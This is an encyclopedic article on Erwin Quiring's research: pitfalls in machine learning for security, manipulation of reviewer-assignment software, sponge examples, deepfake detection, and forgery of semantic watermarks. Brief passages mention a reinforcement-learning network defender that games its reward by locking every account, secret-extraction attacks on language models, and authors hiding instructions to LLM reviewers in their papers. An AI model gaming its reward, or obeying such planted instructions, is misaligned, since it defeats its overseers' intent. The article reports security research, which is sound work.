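Two shorter versions brought the study to a wider audience without adding new data. In September 2023, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2023) published *Lessons Learned on Machine Learning for Computer Security* in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The preprint, *Taking the Red Pill*, explains the pitfalls through MetaCortex, a fictional company whose vulnerability detector does well on a benchmark but disappoints customers. It also describes each pitfall in one line of a table, and advises researchers to avoid errors where they can and acknowledge the rest.

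In November 2024, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) published a shorter version of the original paper in *Communications of the ACM* as *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, and referred readers to the 2022 version for most of the recommendations. In an accompanying commentary, *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Battista Biggio (2024) endorsed the study and called for software that helps automate the design and debugging of models. Biggio, a professor at the University of Cagliari, had previously written a paper on Android malware with Arp and Rieck.

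### Language models and other extensions

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to security research that uses or studies large language models. Quiring is the twelfth of the paper's 15 authors, who also include Arp and Wressnegger. The team checked 72 papers from eight security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls, and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the pitfalls found in them.

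Some of the nine pitfalls are new forms of old ones. Researchers may let a language model label their data without checking the labels, for instance, or test a model on data that it has already seen in training. Models may still rely on spurious correlations, and training data from the internet may contain text that an attacker planted there. Other pitfalls are specific to how language models work:

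- Training on the output of other models can make a model worse with each generation.
- Software may cut off an input that is too long for the model.
- Results may depend on the wording of a single prompt.
- Researchers may draw conclusions about models that they did not test.
- They may fail to state exactly which version of a model they used.

The last of these, which the team called model ambiguity, was fully present in 53 papers and partly present in nine. None of these papers discussed it. To measure its effect, Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hate speech in which the model was identified only as "GPT-4". Three versions from the GPT-4 family found 82, 41 and 62 per cent of the hateful posts.

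They also tested how well models kept a secret when users tried to trick them into revealing it. Many people run compressed copies of open models to save memory. In one distribution of CodeLlama, the strongest compression raised the attacks' success rate from 18 to 70 per cent, but in the same distribution of Llama 2, it lowered the rate from 6 to 2 per cent. Researchers therefore need to report the compression level, but the results do not support a general rule that compression makes models easier to attack.

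The evidence on leaked test data is more mixed. The reviewers counted 47 affected papers, but judged 27 of them only "likely" to have the problem, typically because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. In a controlled experiment, adding a fifth of the test data to the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. The team then gave seven models the first halves of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from a public vulnerability dataset, and no model completed any of them correctly. This does not rule out leakage, because a model may benefit from data it cannot reproduce, but it is a reason for caution about the "likely" cases.

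Eight of the 15 reviewed papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could take no more than 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Across three common datasets, 49 per cent of the vulnerable functions were longer than that. In some of these tests, the input may have been cut off before the faulty line.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Pierazzi was a co-author, but Quiring was not involved. The team identified 11 pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper in 66 security papers. Some of these errors have no close equivalent in the 2022 list. With badly chosen rewards, for example, a program meant to defend a computer network may learn to lock every account, which earns a high score but makes the network useless.

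Other researchers have begun to automate the search for pitfalls. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for signs of them in a paper's text. On the 30 papers that Quiring's team had reviewed, the tool detected seven of the pitfalls with F1 scores above 0.92. This is a step towards the automation that Biggio had called for, although the tool helps people review finished papers rather than design experiments. Thirty papers are too few to show how reliable it would be on new ones.

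## Bochum, ICSI in Berkeley and the move to consulting (from 2022)

Quiring stayed at TU Braunschweig for some months after his doctorate. He still listed the university as his affiliation at a workshop in May 2022, but by 14 November he was a postdoctoral researcher at Ruhr University Bochum.

In Bochum he belonged to CASA ("Cybersecurity in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries"), a research cluster funded by the German Research Foundation. CASA's profile of him, *Erwin Quiring*, lists him in its hub for secure systems. It also gives the years 2019 to 2025, which are the dates of the cluster's first phase, not of his employment. Some CASA researchers also belong to the university's Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security. One is Yuval Yarom, a professor of computer security, according to CASA's *Yuval Yarom Receives Two Distinguished Paper Awards at CCS 2024*.

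Quiring probably worked at the chair for machine learning. On the chair's news page, Ruhr University Bochum describes Andreas Müller, a doctoral student there, as working under Quiring and Asja Fischer, but Quiring could have supervised him without being employed by the chair.

During his time in Bochum, he was also affiliated with the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, California. *No more Reviewer #2* (Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, 2023) listed both institutions for him in March 2023, and *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) still did in October 2024. His papers from December 2024 onwards list only Bochum. Researchers often keep an affiliation on their papers after a stay has ended, so his exact dates at ICSI are unclear. The German Academic Exchange Service may have paid for the stay. Müller and Quiring (2024)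 thanked it for fellowships in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, but did not say who held them.

### A talk on trust in machine learning

On 14 November 2022, Quiring gave a talk at King's College London. In the announcement (*CYS Research Seminar*, 2022), he asked whether we can trust machine learning in uses such as malware detection, face recognition and autonomous driving. "Unfortunately, the answer is No," he wrote, because attackers can manipulate learning methods in several ways.

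His reasons were the three subjects of his dissertation: attacks on real objects such as PDF files, weaknesses in the mapping such as image scaling, and the connection with digital watermarking. The announcement concerns security against attackers, not AI regulation or the wider risks of AI. In announcements of two later joint studies, only his co-authors Konrad Rieck and Jonas Ricker commented.

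### Choosing reviewers

The first of these joint studies applied the distinction between problem space and feature space to scientific papers. Large conferences receive so many submissions that software helps choose reviewers. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked Autobid, an open-source system that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, used in 2017 and 2018.

Autobid counts the words in a submission, and a topic model turns the counts into a mixture of topics. It does the same with each reviewer's published work. If θ*ₓ* is the mixture for the submission and θ*ᵣ* the mixture for the reviewer, their score is

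*b* = θ*ᵣ* · θ*ₓ*

This product is high when both mixtures give weight to the same topics. In the study, the reviewers with the highest scores received the paper.

An attacker who wants a different ranking has to edit the paper. Raising one reviewer's score tends to raise the scores of others in the same field, and, as with source code, one edit can change several word counts at once. The attack therefore alternates between searching for word counts that would give the desired ranking and editing the text toward those counts, for instance with synonyms. After each round of edits, it recounts the words and continues from the new counts.

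The team simulated the symposium's 2022 assignment with all 165 reviewers and 32 real papers. An attacker with full access to the system could remove any assigned reviewer or choose all of them. An attacker with only public information about the conference succeeded in up to 90 per cent of attempts to add a reviewer and 81 per cent of attempts to remove one. The attack would be less reliable if a conference chair changed assignments by hand.

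Some of the edits add text that human readers cannot see. Software that reads the page as an image would ignore this text, but it would not stop edits that use synonyms. BIFOLD's *Adversarial Papers* (2023) reports that the team informed the operators of reviewing systems, and calls the underlying problem unsolved. A later study, *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024), examined collusion between authors and reviewers. A conference platform then introduced safeguards against this form of manipulation.

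Language models that write reviews have since become an easier target. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that authors have put hidden instructions to these models in their papers. It also reports that a single rewrite by a language model is enough to raise a paper's scores.

### Images that use more energy

Müller and Quiring studied attacks that make a model run slower and use more energy. Many image classifiers replace negative intermediate values with zero, and some hardware and software save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Earlier researchers had shown that specially made images, called sponge examples, leave fewer zeros to skip.

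Müller and Quiring found that evenly coloured images have this effect and explained why. A filter that detects a pattern responds weakly to a uniform surface, so its outputs cluster around zero. The network then rescales and shifts these outputs. In common networks, the shift is more often upwards than downwards, and even a slight upward shift can make the whole cluster positive. The outputs for a more varied image are spread out, so many stay negative after the shift, and the network sets them to zero.

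In ResNet-18, one of seven classifiers they tested, the share of non-zero values was 59 per cent for ordinary photographs and 71 per cent for almost uniform images. The earlier attacks reached 67 per cent. On four of the other classifiers, the best earlier attack was slightly stronger. The new method's main advantage was speed. It took at most about eight seconds per image, compared with between 23 and 136 minutes for the earlier attacks. Müller and Quiring counted zeros and did not measure energy directly, so the effect on an operator depends on how much its equipment gains from skipping them.

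The same finding can help save energy. After further training on 2,510 fairly uniform images, ResNet-18 produced 4.5 per cent more zeros on such images.

This paper probably won the workshop Best Paper Award listed in Quiring's profile. It appeared in May 2024 at the Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop (2024), where he was also on the programme committee. The organisers offered $1,500 for the best full-length paper, but their website does not name the winner. The other candidate is a 2022 study of deepfake detection, from when the event was still called the Deep Learning and Security Workshop (2022).

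### Detecting generated images

The deepfake study grew out of Vera Wesselkamp's bachelor's thesis, which Rieck, Quiring and Daniel Arp supervised. The thesis won an "AI Talent" award in December 2021, according to TU Braunschweig's *Manipulated deepfakes, learning algorithms for robots and curiosity for better AI* (2021).

In *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*, Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022) worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. A GAN enlarges an image in several steps, which leaves a regular pattern in the image's frequencies, comparable to the fingerprint of a camera sensor. All images from the same GAN share this pattern, so an attacker can estimate it from many images and weaken it in a new one without access to the detector.

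The team tried four versions of this attack on four GANs, each trained once on faces and once on bedrooms. The best detector, a neural network, had been right about 99 per cent of the time. When the team removed the highest frequencies, the network classified 90 to 92 per cent of the generated bedrooms and 93 to 100 per cent of the faces as real. No version fooled every detector, because the detectors relied on different parts of the pattern. After ordinary blurring, the network also classified every generated face as real, but only 54 to 63 per cent of the bedrooms.

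Ricker and colleagues then measured how common generated faces were on Twitter. They collected 14,989,385 profile pictures from accounts that posted during nine days in March 2023 and discarded those without a sufficiently large face. To train a detector, they used faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which they had uploaded to Twitter and downloaded again so that the platform would compress them.

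The detector identified 7,723 generated pictures, or 0.052 per cent of the total. Only about 43 per cent of the accounts had a suitable portrait, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?* (2024), so the share among portraits was about 0.12 per cent. Manual checks suggested that 1.4 per cent of the detections were wrong and that the detector missed about 3 per cent of the fakes it was designed to find. These were only faces from StyleGAN2, the generator behind that website, so the total number of generated faces was probably higher.

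More than half of the accounts with generated faces had been created in 2023, and some had appeared in batches of hundreds within hours. Nine months later, Twitter had blocked over half of them. Many of the accounts posted near-identical messages about giveaways, cryptocurrencies or pornography, while others posted about the war in Ukraine, vaccination or elections.

### How semantic watermarks work

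Both studies relied on traces that image generators leave by accident. A company that runs a generator can instead watermark its images. Quiring returned to watermarks in a study with Müller, Fischer, Denis Lukovnikov and Jonas Thietke, published in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

These generators are latent diffusion models. They start with random numbers, called the starting noise, and gradually turn them into a compressed version of a picture, which another component expands to full size. A semantic watermark is a pattern in the starting noise. To check a picture, the company runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the pattern.

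The two main methods are Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. Tree-Ring places circular patterns in the frequencies of the noise and shows only that a picture came from the company's generator. Gaussian Shading can also identify the user. It encrypts a user number as a string of bits, and each bit determines whether a value in the noise is positive or negative.

The watermark affects details such as the shape and arrangement of objects, so it survives compression and other common changes well. It also requires no change to the generator. Its security depends on the assumption that only the company can run the process backwards, because only the company has the model.

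### Why they can be forged

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this assumption is wrong. A different, publicly available model can often estimate the starting noise well enough. The attacker needs only one watermarked picture, such as one another user published.

The attacker can use the estimated noise to generate a new picture with the same watermark, or alter an existing photograph until its estimated noise resembles that of the watermarked picture. In either case, the company's detector finds the watermark and may then classify a real photograph of the moon landing as AI-generated, or attribute a harmful picture to an innocent user. The attack worked better the more similarly the two models compressed pictures.

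The team used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the attacker's model against four others. The table shows how often the detector accepted a forgery. For altered photographs, it gives the results after 100 rounds of changes. The team considered the image quality acceptable up to that point.

| Company's model | Gaussian Shading, altered photograph | Gaussian Shading, new picture | Tree-Ring, altered photograph | Tree-Ring, new picture |
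|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| SDXL | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| PixArt-Σ | 94% | 93% | 78% | 88% |
| FLUX.1 | 86% | 66% | 20% | 13% |

Whenever the detector accepted a Gaussian Shading forgery, it also attributed the picture to the wrong user. FLUX.1, which differs most from the attacker's model, was the hardest target. When the attacker could make several attempts per picture, success on FLUX.1 rose to 88 per cent for Gaussian Shading and 35 per cent for Tree-Ring. Even the lower Tree-Ring success rates are well above the 1 per cent rate at which its detector mistakenly accepts unmarked pictures.

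An older attack, which averages 5,000 watermarked pictures, forged Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 in 90 per cent of cases but never worked against Gaussian Shading. The new attack is therefore not always the strongest, but it works against both methods and needs far fewer pictures.

Altering a photograph visibly degrades it. After 100 rounds, the altered photographs scored about 21 decibels on a scale of image similarity, below the 30 that Wesselkamp and colleagues had required. Müller and colleagues attributed the low values to slightly shifted edges and relied on a second measure, designed to reflect human perception. Because faces and text degraded most, they added a way to protect selected areas.

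The same method in reverse removed watermarks. After 100 rounds, the Gaussian Shading watermark was undetectable on all four models, and after 150 rounds, the Tree-Ring detector recognised fewer than 15 per cent of the pictures as watermarked.

Genuine watermarks become weaker when someone compresses a picture or adds noise, and many forgeries scored as well as these damaged originals. A detection threshold strict enough to exclude the forgeries would therefore also reject genuine watermarked pictures.

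### The cryptography behind the watermark

In a companion paper, Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, examined whether outsiders can recognise pictures marked with Gaussian Shading. The method encrypts the repeated user number *s* with a secret key *k* and a nonce η, a value that should be used only once:

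*c* = *K*(*k*, η) ⊕ *s*

Here *K* is a string of random-looking bits, and ⊕ flips each bit of *s* wherever *K* has a 1. The result *c* determines the signs in the starting noise. The Gaussian Shading paper proved that nobody without the key can detect the watermark, but the proof covered only users who generate a single picture. The paper also did not specify how to choose the key and the nonce.

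Suppose that a company always uses the same key and nonce for a user. An attacker has one of this user's pictures and must decide whether a second picture has the same watermark or none, with both equally likely. The attacker estimates the starting noise of each and compares the signs. Ideally, two watermarked pictures always match, while an unmarked one matches only with a tiny probability ε. The attacker is then right with probability

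½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − ε) = 1 − ε/2

which is almost certainty. If the company uses a new nonce for every picture, the attacker would have to recognise the cipher's output without the key. Thietke and colleagues proved that the probability of success then stays negligibly close to ½, provided that the cipher is secure.

Reusing the nonce also makes a user's pictures more alike. On a measure of variety, unmarked pictures scored 0.630, pictures with new nonces 0.627 and pictures with a repeated nonce 0.547. But new nonces are less practical, because the company must store one for every picture it has generated and try them all during each check.

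A rival method, PRC, avoids this by hiding the nonce in the picture itself. Its designers had compared it with the insecure configuration of Gaussian Shading, so Thietke and colleagues thought a fair comparison had yet to be made. PRC uses pseudorandom error-correcting codes, and cryptographers have since begun to attack one family of them. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) cites an August 2026 cryptanalysis of that family.

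The new proof does not protect against forgery. A forger who copies the starting noise also copies the encrypted user number, which the company can still decrypt with the original nonce.

### New defences

Müller and colleagues had called for fundamental changes to semantic watermarks, and several groups have since proposed some. One approach makes the watermark depend on what the picture shows. If someone transfers the watermark from a picture of a cat to a photograph of the moon landing, it no longer fits the content. *SEAL* (2025) does this without a database of past pictures and reports resistance to the new type of forgery. *SemBind* (2026) also ties the watermark to the content. It tests its method against the two attacks by Müller and colleagues, which it describes as more powerful and more general than a faster attack by Jain and colleagues. In principle, a forged picture with much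 the same content as the original could still pass such a check.

*CSGuard* (2026) tries to prevent forgery with compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) examines when forgery succeeds, which the experiments had left open. It argues that a forger without the company's model can never reduce distortion below a certain level, and bases a defence on this limit. The poor results against FLUX.1 fit this argument. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (November 2026) cites both the forgery study and *SemBind*.

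### From Bochum to _fbeta

By 2026, Quiring's profile described him as a consultant and AI research scientist at the firm _fbeta. It is unclear when he started there or whether he came directly from Bochum. An undated list of former members of Rieck's group at TU Berlin (*Research Team*) still places him in Bochum, but such lists are often out of date. He may have left Bochum around the end of CASA's first phase in 2025.
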